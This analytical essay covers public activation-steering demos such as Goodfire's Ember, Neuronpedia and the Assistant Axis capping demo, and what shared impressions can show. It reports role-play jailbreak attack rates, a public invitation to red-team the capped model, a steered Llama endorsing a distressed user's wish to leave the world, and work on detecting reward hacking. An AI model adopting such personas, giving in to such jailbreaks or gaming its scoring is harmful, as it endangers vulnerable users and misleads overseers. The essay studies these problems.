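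The first comments under Goodfire's forum announcement, *Play with SAEs on Llama 3*, were enthusiastic. One user praised the range of concepts, the clarity of the labels and how easy the features were to find. The user was also impressed by how effective the features were, "as long as you don't turn them up too much", and hoped for a version with alarms for when a chosen feature became active. A few early comments from people who had been waiting for such a tool are weak evidence of how ordinary visitors found it. The team wrote in the announcement that expecting people to use the system had made them improve it.

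### Goodfire's case against relying on prompts

In November 2024 Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, described what the company thought steering could do that prompts could not. Goodfire was preparing to sell the product, so these are a vendor's claims. Ho acknowledged that developers would still write a careful system prompt and use steering where the prompt fell short, and that they would still need fine-tuning to teach a model new facts.

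Ho's main argument was that prompts force binary choices, while features can be set anywhere along a scale. As an example, Ho used a chart of average reply length as Goodfire turned up a conciseness feature. The chart shows that steering can vary length by degrees, but a prompt can do the same by asking for 50, 100 or 200 words. Ho would need to compare the two methods to support the claim.

Ho also described a company with ten groups of customers who want different amounts of detail. Adjusting features for each group would be more convenient than maintaining ten prompts, provided the features worked predictably. Other examples included sliders for an assistant's manner, 20 percent more balloons in a picture, and fewer trumpets in a song. Ho wrote that "None of these can be achieved with prompting alone", which is hard to accept for an assistant's manner, since users routinely ask for a different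 one in a prompt. The claim is more plausible for editing one region of an image.

The preview had also included "Conscious Llama", which combined several features to make the model engage deeply with questions about consciousness. Ho presented this as something the base model does not do. To show that steering had achieved what a prompt could not, Goodfire would have had to compare it with the base model prompted to discuss consciousness in that way.

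### Ember and a larger model

On 23 December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, an API that let developers steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from their own programs. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, developers could search for features, edit them, see which were active in their own data, and save their edits as a variant of the model. The launch also included Auto Steer, which outside researchers later tested.

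On the same day, Goodfire published *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, which includes an example of steering making a model's replies less accurate. The team asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude scored each reply from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, the reply contained a few touches of pirate speech, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, except for the galaxy's size. At 1, many were wrong, and the model had replaced astronomical quantities with much smaller ones in knots and other nautical units. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but Claude gave the reply a high score.

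Goodfire did not know how steering had damaged the model's recall of facts. It concluded that people still need to read steered replies themselves, because a judge model may miss faults it has not been asked to look for. Goodfire's broader evaluation probably had the same weakness. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) describes how the company asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate steered replies from 0 to 10 for the coherence of the behaviour and relevance to the task. The prompts included factual questions, but neither criterion requires the facts to be right.

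The team also found that steering and detection work best with different SAEs. Steering worked better with fewer features, fewer of them active at once, and a layer near the middle of the model. The company expected classifiers, which use feature activations to sort text, to work better with more features and an earlier or later layer. In one of its examples, a classifier built on three features identified the sentiment of financial text with 75 percent accuracy.

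Preventing jailbreaks was among the uses of Ember that most excited Goodfire. It used prompts from StrongREJECT, a public dataset, to test a version of the model that turned up its refusal feature whenever it detected a jailbreak. Goodfire claimed a drastic improvement with no effect on performance, latency or cost. This is consistent with the pirate example, because conditional steering leaves a conversation alone until something triggers it. The downside then depends largely on how often harmless requests trigger a refusal.

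The company named three early partners: the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Haize Labs, which tests models for weaknesses. It also listed three uses, without matching them to partners. Only one, improving scores on safety benchmarks by activating relevant features, clearly involved steering. The others were extracting scientific knowledge from specialised models and investigating how a model represents personal information.

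Rakuten's later use of Goodfire's work is better documented. In a February 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Bissell and Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said Rakuten used Goodfire's technology to find personal information in users' queries before sending the queries to outside providers. The system had to mark the exact tokens to remove, in both English and Japanese, and Goodfire could not train it on real customers' data. It reads a model's activations without changing them, so its success is evidence for monitoring rather than steering.

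### Which features Goodfire removed

For Ember, Goodfire continued to moderate features as it had in the preview. It removed about 30 percent of the features in the Llama 3.1 8B SAE and about 3.5 percent in the Llama 3.3 70B SAE. Goodfire says both figures include dead features, which were never active. It doesn't report how many of the removed features were harmful, so the gap doesn't show that the smaller model had more dangerous concepts.

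Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content. Goodfire traced them to the chat data used to train the SAEs, which contains conversations of that kind. *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* (McGrath) lists harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours as the categories for removal. Removing a feature stopped users from adjusting it but did not change the model, which is one reason to filter inputs and outputs as well. Goodfire and Haize Labs also used feature steering for red-teaming, which means looking for a model's failures before malicious users find them.

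### Steering a picture

Paint with Ember, released in 2025, gave users of an image model much finer control than a chat window could. They could paint a concept onto part of the canvas, drag it elsewhere, erase it, or change what it consisted of. Goodfire built this on a table A with one row for each of the 256 patches in an image and one column for each of the SAE's 10,240 features. A standard technique called non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

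A ≈ S · F

S records how strongly each concept is present in each patch, and F records how much each feature contributes to each concept. Painting, dragging and erasing change S, while adjusting a concept's ingredients changes F. Goodfire found that three to eight concepts usually gave the most intuitive division of an image.

The SAE had no single feature for a whole cat's head. Painting with a blend of features produced a recognisable cat's head, but painting with only the strongest of them produced an odd creature. Other features represented actions. Painting the "fighting" feature between two animals made them face each other and bare their teeth. A feature for hands on the face in distress made a monkey look agitated and raise its paws, without adding human hands.

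Strad used the tool to make a picture from an ocean wave, tall grass, a pyramid and skyscraper facades. In the company's demonstration, lowering the "mane" ingredient of a lion's face made it look more like a tiger, and Strad suggested that the model might understand a tiger as a lion minus its mane. The edit shows that the remaining features can produce a tiger-like face in that picture, but it doesn't show that the model represents tigers that way.

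Images also make the result easier to judge. A user can see immediately that a cat's head has come out wrong, whereas a reader who knows little astronomy might accept the pirate's account of Andromeda. In the podcast, Deng similarly said that people can grasp features much faster when they can see them.

### The end of the public service

In April 2025 Goodfire added a note to the Ember announcement saying that the product had become a general platform for many kinds of AI model, and that the Llama service was an early application of it. In February 2026 the company put its deprecation notice for the demo interface and the API at the top of several older posts, without giving a reason.

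That same month, Deng, the head of product, told Latent Space that Goodfire had tried steering with its first API and found that it "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". The company had gone back to work on the method and hired researchers who specialised in it. Deng did not give this as the reason for ending the service. The admission is still striking, because Ho had argued little more than a year earlier that steering could be significantly more powerful than prompting or fine-tuning.

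Deng also reported disappointing results with SAEs as detectors. In many cases, classifiers trained directly on a model's activations recognised unwanted behaviour better than those trained on SAE features. The Rakuten project was an exception, which Deng attributed partly to its noisy training data.

Goodfire was still working on steering. During the interview, Bissell steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, while it searched a large codebase for a bug. When Bissell turned up a feature for Gen Z slang, the model adopted the slang in its reasoning and replies while it kept using its software tools. Shawn Wang, one of the hosts, observed that the public mostly associated steering with tricks like this. Deng said the company wanted steering to be useful for more than style, but thought that making a model an expert legal reasoner would need much more sophisticated interventions.

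Goodfire had released the SAEs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in January 2025, and the deprecation notice does not mention them. Researchers could download them and steer Llama on their own machines, but Goodfire's example notebooks relied on the Ember API. Visitors without programming skills or suitable hardware lost much more than researchers did.

Goodfire now sells Silico, a platform for companies that build or fine-tune their own models. Its customers are mainly developers, who use it to shape a model before other people talk to it. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises an agent that plans and runs experiments, checks on a model's internals, and tools for correcting its behaviour during development. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an introduction to a podcast with the company's technical chief, Dan Balsam, enterprise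 customers pay $1,000 a month per user. Research projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can cost more than a million dollars, and the company planned grants and special prices for safety researchers.

Much of Goodfire's recent work is on detecting model behaviour. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes classifiers that use a model's activations to detect when it cheats on the measure used to score it. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, as OpenAI staff tried to understand how their AI had caused security breaches.

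### From features back to neurons

By late 2026 some of the researchers behind these demos were questioning whether they needed SAEs. Researchers had turned to SAEs because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones, and that a second network must separate the concepts before anyone can study them.

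Nick Cammarata, who had worked on Paint with Ember, rejected that explanation in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argued that the field had misread its best-known examples and that a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs usually grow out of one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the original letters. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately and estimated that roughly 90 percent had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The models and tools differ, and Cammarata warns that the new figures depend on what counts as a single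 job and how many weak activations are included.

The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from a newer Qwen model. Thomas McGrath, who led the research for the 2024 preview, is a co-author. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 percent. They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, much as Goodfire had proposed for features two years earlier. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. The team also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens, which is harder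 to do with a vague or mistaken description.

These tests mostly measure which text activates a neuron. Anyone offering neurons as sliders would also need to know what the model writes when a user turns one up, and the labels in Goodfire's preview had been least dependable at predicting that. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do.

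## Neuronpedia: an open steering service and the traces its users leave

When Goodfire withdrew its API in February 2026, people could still steer Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE on Neuronpedia. The site had added the model "by popular demand" in November 2025 and enabled steering on the 22nd, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Neuronpedia is free and is meant to speed up interpretability research. Outside groups, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and independent researchers, supply much of its material.

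### Steering a model on the page

A visitor first chooses a model, then either picks a preset or searches the feature labels for a concept. Each chosen feature has its own strength slider. When the visitor sends a message, the default model's reply appears on the left and the steered model's on the right. A "Share" button saves the chat and creates a link to it.

Because the search relies on labels, a poor label can make a useful feature hard to find. For example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "the". A visitor to the feature's Neuronpedia page then had OpenAI's o4-mini write another description, which mentions Scripture, Christ and other terms from Christian doctrine. Someone looking for religious features would have been unlikely to find this one by its first label.

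The default reply gives visitors a comparison that Golden Gate Claude did not. However, language models normally choose each token partly at random, so two replies can differ even without steering. Visitors can fix the seed, the number that determines those random choices, so that the same settings produce the same output. If they then move only the slider, any change in the reply comes from the slider. That change may not all reflect the feature's meaning, because one different word early in a reply can alter everything after it. Trying several seeds helps separate the feature's effect from these knock-on changes.

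Longer chats are harder to compare. The visitor sends both models the same messages, but after the first exchange the two models have different conversation histories. By the fourth or fifth message, the visitor's text may make sense as a response to only one of them.

Two of the advanced settings matter more than their names suggest. One controls whether steering also applies to the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. Goodfire suspected that many influential features were active on those tokens. The other, the presence penalty, makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. Raising it could hide repetition, which is often a sign that the steering is set too high.

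### What the numbers in a request do

Programmers can send the same requests through an API. In the documentation's example, they ask Gemma 2 2B to continue the words "The most iconic structure on Earth is" for up to 48 tokens, while steering feature 3124 at layer 20. The feature's strength is 38.5 and the multiplier is 4. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, sᵢ its strength and m the multiplier, the default method gives:

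h′ = h + m·Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ

With a single feature, this adds 4 × 38.5 = 154 times the feature's direction to every token's activation. Halving the multiplier would reduce that to 77. The multiplier applies to every feature in the request, so at the original setting of 4, a second feature with strength 10 would be added at 40, and the proportions between the features would stay the same.

miLLM, a separate steering tool that uses the same scale, gives a rough idea of how large these numbers are. Its guide describes strengths of 5 to 50 as moderate and 100 to 300 as very strong or extreme, and warns that output often becomes repetitive or incoherent above 100. By that guide, the slider value in Neuronpedia's example looks moderate, but the multiplier takes the total well into the extreme range. The useful range varies with the SAE and the layer, so the guide can't predict whether this request would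 produce nonsense.

The same strength has different effects under different steering methods, so someone who copies the strength from a shared chat but not the method could get a very different result.

Signed-in users can upload their own vectors, such as those computed from pairs of contrasting examples. Neuronpedia's sample upload is a "dinosaurs" vector for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with a default strength of 44. At the same strength, a vector twice as long pushes the activations twice as far.

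The API allows 240 steering requests an hour, so a user could try 12 strengths on 20 prompts in that time. That is enough to find a workable setting for one feature but not to survey thousands.

### From a game to a research service

Neuronpedia began as a reference work for neurons. Its creator, the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, started it in the summer of 2023 with data on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025). Lin turned neuron labelling into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players read passages that activated a neuron and explained what the passages had in common, and a language model scored their explanations.

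Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The scoring was an imperfect measure of quality because it often ignored context. If a neuron activated on "cat" only after a colour, as in "blue cat", a player who wrote "the word cat" could outscore one who had noticed the colour.

Lin concluded that the game served only one narrow research question and closed it in early 2024. On the advice of researcher Joseph Bloom, Neuronpedia shifted to supporting interpretability researchers more broadly. In March 2024, it opened what it calls the world's first interpretability API.

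The Gemma Scope demo brought beginners back that July. Google PAIR, a Google research group, embedded it in an illustrated explainer and invited readers to change the steering strength and see what happened. The explainer also maps all 16,384 features in the demo's SAE. Many of them concern programming, which Google PAIR thinks probably reflects the training data. If so, the sliders available to visitors depend partly on what text the SAE's makers used.

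Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2*, a sequel released in December 2025, is for people who already know the basics. It directs visitors to safety-relevant features of Gemma 3 27B, whereas Goodfire had kept harmful features out of its public service.

Lin released Neuronpedia's code and data in March 2025 so that anyone could run a copy with their own models, publicly or privately. To show how easily others could adapt it, Lin had an AI coding agent build an app called "Steerify" from a single prompt. The team also made a prototype for red-teaming by slightly modifying the steering page. In August 2025, the site added steering to its circuit tracer, a tool that maps which features contribute to a particular output (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Users could then change a feature on the map and test whether it had the effect the map implied.

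The site hosted 11 models when Lin open-sourced its code and listed more than 40 by late 2026, though visitors can steer only some of them. In November 2026 it returned to its original subject, neurons, adding 8.6 million of them from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

### What is known about use

Neuronpedia has not published a count of steering sessions. Its documentation, blog and home page give the number of models, features and explanations, but these figures don't measure how many people use steering.

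Neuronpedia's operator should be able to count saved steers, because under the site's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, each one is stored in a database so the site can show the result again without rerunning the model. Nobody else can browse these records unless the user shares a link. The site's hosting provider also collects anonymised statistics on visits. Researchers may export what users contribute, such as explanations of features, but without email or IP addresses. Even a published total of saved steers would be hard to interpret, because one researcher's program could account for thousands of steers and a popular shared chat might count only once however many people opened it.

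Shared chats are the most direct public evidence of what people do on the steering page, but they have the same selection effect as the Golden Gate Claude transcripts. People have little reason to share a chat in which the slider did nothing. The presets add to this effect because each comes with a saved example that someone chose to demonstrate it.

Research and software leave clearer traces. Andy Arditi and a colleague reproduced earlier work on features linked to misaligned personas, and Neuronpedia hosts their features with steering examples for Llama 3.1 8B. The site also hosts concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering with prompting. The engineer who built an Eiffel Tower version of Golden Gate Claude found the feature for it in Neuronpedia's listings. In October 2026, the site added Drift Calibrator, an interface from an MIT Media Lab study.

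*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes four community projects. It describes only one, InterpKit, as a steering tool. With one command, a user can compute a direction from two contrasting words, apply it to a model and print the default and steered outputs together. The other three are for analysing maps of a model's reasoning, repeating published experiments and comparing features.

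These traces suggest that researchers and programmers are an important part of the audience. When Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B, it told readers that the model had arrived in time for their replies to reviewers at ICLR, a major AI conference. But people who publish or write code are also the most likely to leave a public record. A student who tried the Gemma Scope sliders for an afternoon or a company running a private copy would leave none.

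### A public challenge to a capped model

Neuronpedia's Assistant Axis demo, launched in January 2026, shows an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B beside one capped to keep it closer to its usual assistant persona. The demo page, Lu's *Assistant Axis* (2026), offers a free chat and example conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud. A scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant" shows where each model's activations fall. Anthropic warned that some of the material refers to self-harm.

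In their announcement, Chanin and colleagues invited readers to red-team the capped model with their own chats and share the results, adding "I'm curious how easily it can be done." This was a harder test of steering than a demo in which a model takes up a new subject, because visitors were trying to defeat the intervention.

Lu and colleagues had already measured how well capping withstands a standard set of attacks. They used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt telling the model to play a character likely to answer it. Without capping or any other steering, the three models gave harmful answers to 65.3 to 88.5 percent of these, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when the questions came without the character prompts. The team used a language model to rate the answers, and its ratings matched a human evaluator's on 91.6 percent of a sample of 200.

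They then tested capping on two of the models, Llama and Qwen. Relative to the uncapped rate, harmful answers fell by nearly 60 percent according to the paper and by roughly 50 percent according to Anthropic's summary. If a 60 percent reduction applied across the range above, about 26 to 35 percent of the attacks would still succeed, many times the rate for the questions alone. The team chose the layers and threshold by comparing settings on these same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

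The demo's isolation and sycophancy examples concern a different problem, in which a model leaves its usual persona without being attacked. To study this, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama claimed a special relationship with the user and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped version identified the signs of serious distress and suggested seeking contact with other people.

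For these comparisons, the team replayed the simulated user's original messages to the capped model, so the user never reacted to the capped model's replies. Visitors to the demo can change tactics after each reply, so the public challenge usefully adds to the paper, but only if someone collects the results.

Neither Neuronpedia nor Anthropic has published a tally of the public's attempts. In a Hacker News thread about Lu and colleagues' paper, commenters argued over the method but reported no tests of the demo. One praised it as incredible research that could prevent a great deal of harm. Another called the stabilised replies "sickening" and feared that the method would ruin models for fiction and role-play. The paper tested instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, but not fiction, so its results can't show whether that fear is justified. Lu and colleagues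 also found that requests to write in a particular author's voice tend to move a model away from the assistant end, so capping could plausibly make it worse at them.

The AI HEART Project, which studies conversations between people and AI, has criticized Lu and colleagues' method. Its critique mentions outside testers who reported failures, but gives no success rates to compare with the paper's. The project itself objects that a model can stay in character as a helpful assistant and still do harm, for example by repeatedly going over the same worries with someone in distress. In the paper's experiments, models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but those experiments used openly harmful questions, which would not detect the slower harm the project describes.

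### Steering to explain an answer

Steering can also help people understand why a model gave a particular answer. In the Jacobian lens demo, which Neuronpedia opened in July 2026, the lens lists "spiders" when Qwen answers the question about the legs of web-spinning animals. This doesn't establish that Qwen uses the word to reach its answer, but a visitor can test that by swapping "spider" for "ant". If the answer changes from eight to six, the model was probably relying on the concept.

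In the version of the swap that *Jacobian Lens Playground* uses, the software first finds how much of each word's direction is present in the activation. The two directions are not generally at right angles, so measuring each one separately would count any overlap twice. The software avoids this by finding the pair of amounts, a and b, that together best reproduce the part of the activation lying in the plane of the two directions, u and w. It then exchanges them:

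h′ = h + (b − a)·(u − w)

If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap removes 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". The user doesn't have to choose a strength, because the amounts already in the activation determine the size of the change. A swap can still be too strong if it applies at many layers. Neuronpedia found that this happened easily on smaller models, where users had to select fewer layers to get the result they wanted.

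Transluce had built Monitor for this kind of diagnosis almost two years earlier. Monitor users start with a puzzling answer and look for the neurons behind it, much as Goodfire's users could trace a reply to its features. This differs from Neuronpedia's steering page, where visitors usually start with a concept and look at its effect. Using automated measures, Transluce (2024) judged Monitor's neuron descriptions to be about as good as a human expert's.

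In Transluce's best-known example, Llama was asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger and wrongly chose 9.11. Monitor showed that the active neurons included groups associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. Either association could explain the mistake, since 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When Transluce suppressed these kinds of neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

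The correction is evidence that these associations contributed to the error, which the list of active neurons alone could not establish. The explanation would be stronger if suppressing the same neurons also corrected other decimal comparisons and suppressing an equal number of unrelated neurons did not.

One early user applied the method to another well-known weakness of language models, counting letters. Llama had said there were no r's in "berry". The user found that groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, Llama correctly counted two. Leaving them suppressed might make Llama worse at answering questions about prices in India, but someone who only wanted to understand the mistake could switch them back on.

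## What impressions from a public demo can and cannot establish

Llama's corrected count of the r's in "berry" shows that an intervention changed one answer, but not that the same change would help with "strawberry" or that the user could have foreseen the result. When people say that steering works, they may mean any of five things, listed here roughly in order of how much evidence they need:

- The intervention changes the output.
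- The output changes in the way the feature's label describes.
- A user can predict the change before making it.
- A user reaches a goal better by steering than by asking for it in words.
- The change holds across different inputs, even when someone tries to defeat it.

The table gives the most that each kind of public evidence can support.

| Claim | Shared transcript | Steered and default replies side by side | Operator's report |
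|---|---|---|---|
| The output changes | Yes, if the reply is too odd to be ordinary | Yes for that message, with a fixed seed | Yes, if the operator repeated the test |
| It changes as the label describes | For one case | For one case, with some side effects visible | Yes, if it counts failures and tests other directions |
| A user can predict the change | Only if the user wrote the prediction down first | Only if the user wrote the prediction down first | Weakly, because staff know the features well |
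| Steering beats prompting | No | No, unless one reply comes from a prompted model | Only with a fair prompted comparison |
| The change holds up | Can refute it | Can refute it | Only with a failure rate on inputs not used for tuning |

### Whether the label explains the change

Willison's transcript is good evidence that steering changed Claude's output, even without a comparison, because no ordinary assistant puts a gallon of seawater in a pretzel recipe. But a strong enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares learned directions with random ones in four open models. When the models were steered towards a set of school mathematics problems, the learned directions changed average accuracy on 11 tasks by between +1.3 and −6.6 points, while one type of random direction lowered it by 11 to 13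 points. A visitor who sees a steered model become strange or careless therefore can't assume that the chosen concept is responsible.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses a stricter test. A direction for Paris had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about a control concept, such as Tokyo. The control's direction had to have the opposite effect, and random directions had to fail to produce the Paris effect. In five Qwen3 models, 71 to 100 percent of 24 concepts passed. Labels based on what activates part of a model are less dependable. Clamping the single neuron most selective for a concept made the output worse and did not make the concept appear.

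Even a sensible label and a successful edit may not show that an SAE has found a concept the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs in which either the feature directions or the activation patterns were restricted to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. When a slider does nothing, the visitor may have found a useful feature with a bad label. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAE features steer much better when researchers choose the labels by a different method from the one used for Neuronpedia's labels.

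### Whether a user could have predicted it

People post transcripts after they have seen the result, when almost any label seems to fit. Someone who turns up a pirate feature and gets pirate talk will probably judge the label accurate, though few would have predicted that the model would also give the size of a galaxy in knots. To test whether a label helps people predict the model's behavior, a demo would have to record each visitor's guess before showing the reply.

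Visitors to a public demo have only a label and a slider, and even researchers with full access to a model find it difficult to predict how well a vector will steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured how far apart a model's activations were for positive and negative examples of 50 behaviours, and found that this distance did not predict how well the resulting vectors steered. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering worked better when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in a consistent direction. They also found that datasets whose positive and negative activations were better separated were easier to steer, which fits poorly with the 50-behaviour result.

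Experience with one strength setting can also mislead a visitor about others. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering grew with strength, peaked at a low or intermediate level, and then declined as the output deteriorated. A visitor who gets a mild effect at 20 and expects three times as much at 60 may get nonsense. Lessons from one model also don't fully apply to another. When the team added each concept's direction without scaling it, the added vector was 12 to 27 percent as long as the residual vector, depending on the Qwen3 model, and larger models seemed steadily easier to steer. That trend disappeared when the team corrected the unit of strength, the way they measured the effect, or the choice of layer and strength.

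### Whether steering beats asking

Neuronpedia's steering page shows a steered reply beside one from the default model. A visitor who wants shorter answers and turns up a conciseness feature can see what the feature changed, but not whether asking the default model to be brief would have worked as well. Testing that requires a third reply, from an unsteered model given a written instruction. The comparison should also put equal effort into the slider and the prompt, since ten minutes of adjusting sliders will often beat a prompt written in ten seconds.

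Operators could run this comparison, but how credible their reports are depends partly on their interests. Deng's admission about Goodfire's first API is more credible than Ho's earlier claims for steering because it went against the company's marketing, although Deng gave no figures in the interview.

### Why one failure can outweigh many successes

A single genuine transcript can refute a claim that steering always works. If the capped Llama in Neuronpedia's Assistant Axis demo gives one harmful answer, capping doesn't reliably prevent harmful answers, however many attacks it has resisted. It takes many successes to show that failures are rare. If steering works on 20 out of 20 randomly chosen prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Even that limit applies only to prompts like those in the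 test, and attackers look for unusual ones.

Trying a demo once tells a visitor little about how steering works on other inputs. Braun and colleagues found that all seven types of prompt they used to build steering vectors gave a positive effect on average, but results varied widely between inputs, and steering often had the opposite of the intended effect. The form of the question can also matter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering with random vectors of the same length under four answer formats. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original format, about zero with the format reversed, and still large with the other two. Someone who tried only the original format would have thought the effect was more general than it was.

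Operators who adjust a preset until it looks good face a similar problem, because the preset may have side effects that don't show up in the examples used to tune it. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering settings for seven behaviours in four open models, allowing only a small loss on three ability tests, then tested the same settings on new questions. The behavioural effects carried over well, with a correlation of 0.945 between the original and new results. But when the permitted loss was one percentage point, only 37.5 percent of the settings passed both the behaviour and ability tests on the new questions, compared with 72.7 percent when it was three points.

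Public use is good at finding failures that benchmark designers didn't anticipate, because visitors try situations of their own. Users didn't need a theory of self-contradiction to notice that Golden Gate Claude would promise to avoid the bridge and mention it in the same reply. Informal reports are most useful when they include the feature, strength, method and seed, because researchers can then reproduce the failure and test how far it extends. Neuronpedia's shared chats come closer to providing this information than screenshots do.

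### How sharing distorts the rate

Users' posts about a demo can reveal failures, but they may not show how common those failures are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each have one session with a demo and 100 of those sessions produce a striking result. If people post 30 percent of the striking sessions and 1 percent of the 900 dull ones, readers will find 30 striking posts and 9 dull ones. Striking results then make up about 77 percent of posts, although they occurred in only 10 percent of sessions.

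If p is the true rate and people share striking results r times as often as dull ones, the share of striking results among the posts is:

rp / (rp + 1 − p)

The formula doesn't include the total number of posts, so collecting more posts doesn't remove the distortion. Readers could correct for it if they knew r, but demos don't measure r. If people shared striking results only 5 times as often as other results, the same 77 percent would imply a true rate of 40 percent. At 100 times as often, it would imply about 3 percent.

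Journalists and bloggers add another round of selection. If three quarters of posts already show striking results, and a newsletter writer is five times as likely to quote a striking post as a dull one, about 94 percent of the quotations will be striking. This selection can make a demo look worse than it was. The most shareable replies from Golden Gate Claude were often the most absurd, so the record may exaggerate how badly steering damaged ordinary answers.

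The same problem affects who visits, since people who seek out a steering demo probably know more about language models than most and may be more patient with a slider that does nothing. Comparing visitors who used a control with those who ignored it doesn't solve this, because the two groups may have differed from the start. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* examines this difficulty by comparing estimates based on users' own choices with the results of randomised trials.

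### Sliders that only seem to work

Visitors may also feel in control for reasons unrelated to steering. Researchers study this with placebo controls, which look like working settings but don't do what their labels say. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) describes a study in which people browsed a Twitter feed with a slider for post popularity. In the placebo version, the slider filled the feed at random. Participants were more satisfied when they had a slider, whether or not it worked, and the placebo raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed did not match their expectations, participants often blamed themselves.

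A similar reaction would be hard to spot in a steering demo. A visitor who turns up "humour" and gets a dull reply may conclude that they chose the wrong feature or strength. Often they will be right, which makes it easy to excuse a slider that never works. But not everything that gives users a say has this benefit. *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020) found that letting people appeal against moderation decisions did not make the system seem fairer or more trustworthy.

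A larger study by some of the same researchers found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, randomly assigned 762 US adults to browse one of five versions of a feed for a minute. Each version had either no control, a working popularity slider, a slider that showed random batches of posts, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Only about 30 percent of people with a control used it. Those who moved a slider, real or placebo, were probably slightly more satisfied, and using the placebo raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8 to 12 percent.

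Hsu and colleagues suggest that the 2018 slider may have been useful even when it was random. The earlier feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider gave people more to read, while the later feed let everyone keep scrolling. A slider for a random steering direction could similarly give a bored visitor a fresh answer without letting them control what changed.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) also give reason not to assume a strong illusion of control. They found that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it improved their chances. The exceptions reflected participants' existing beliefs that identical options were different. Feature labels could encourage such beliefs, since two sliders with different names look like different options even if neither works.

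### Expectations about AI

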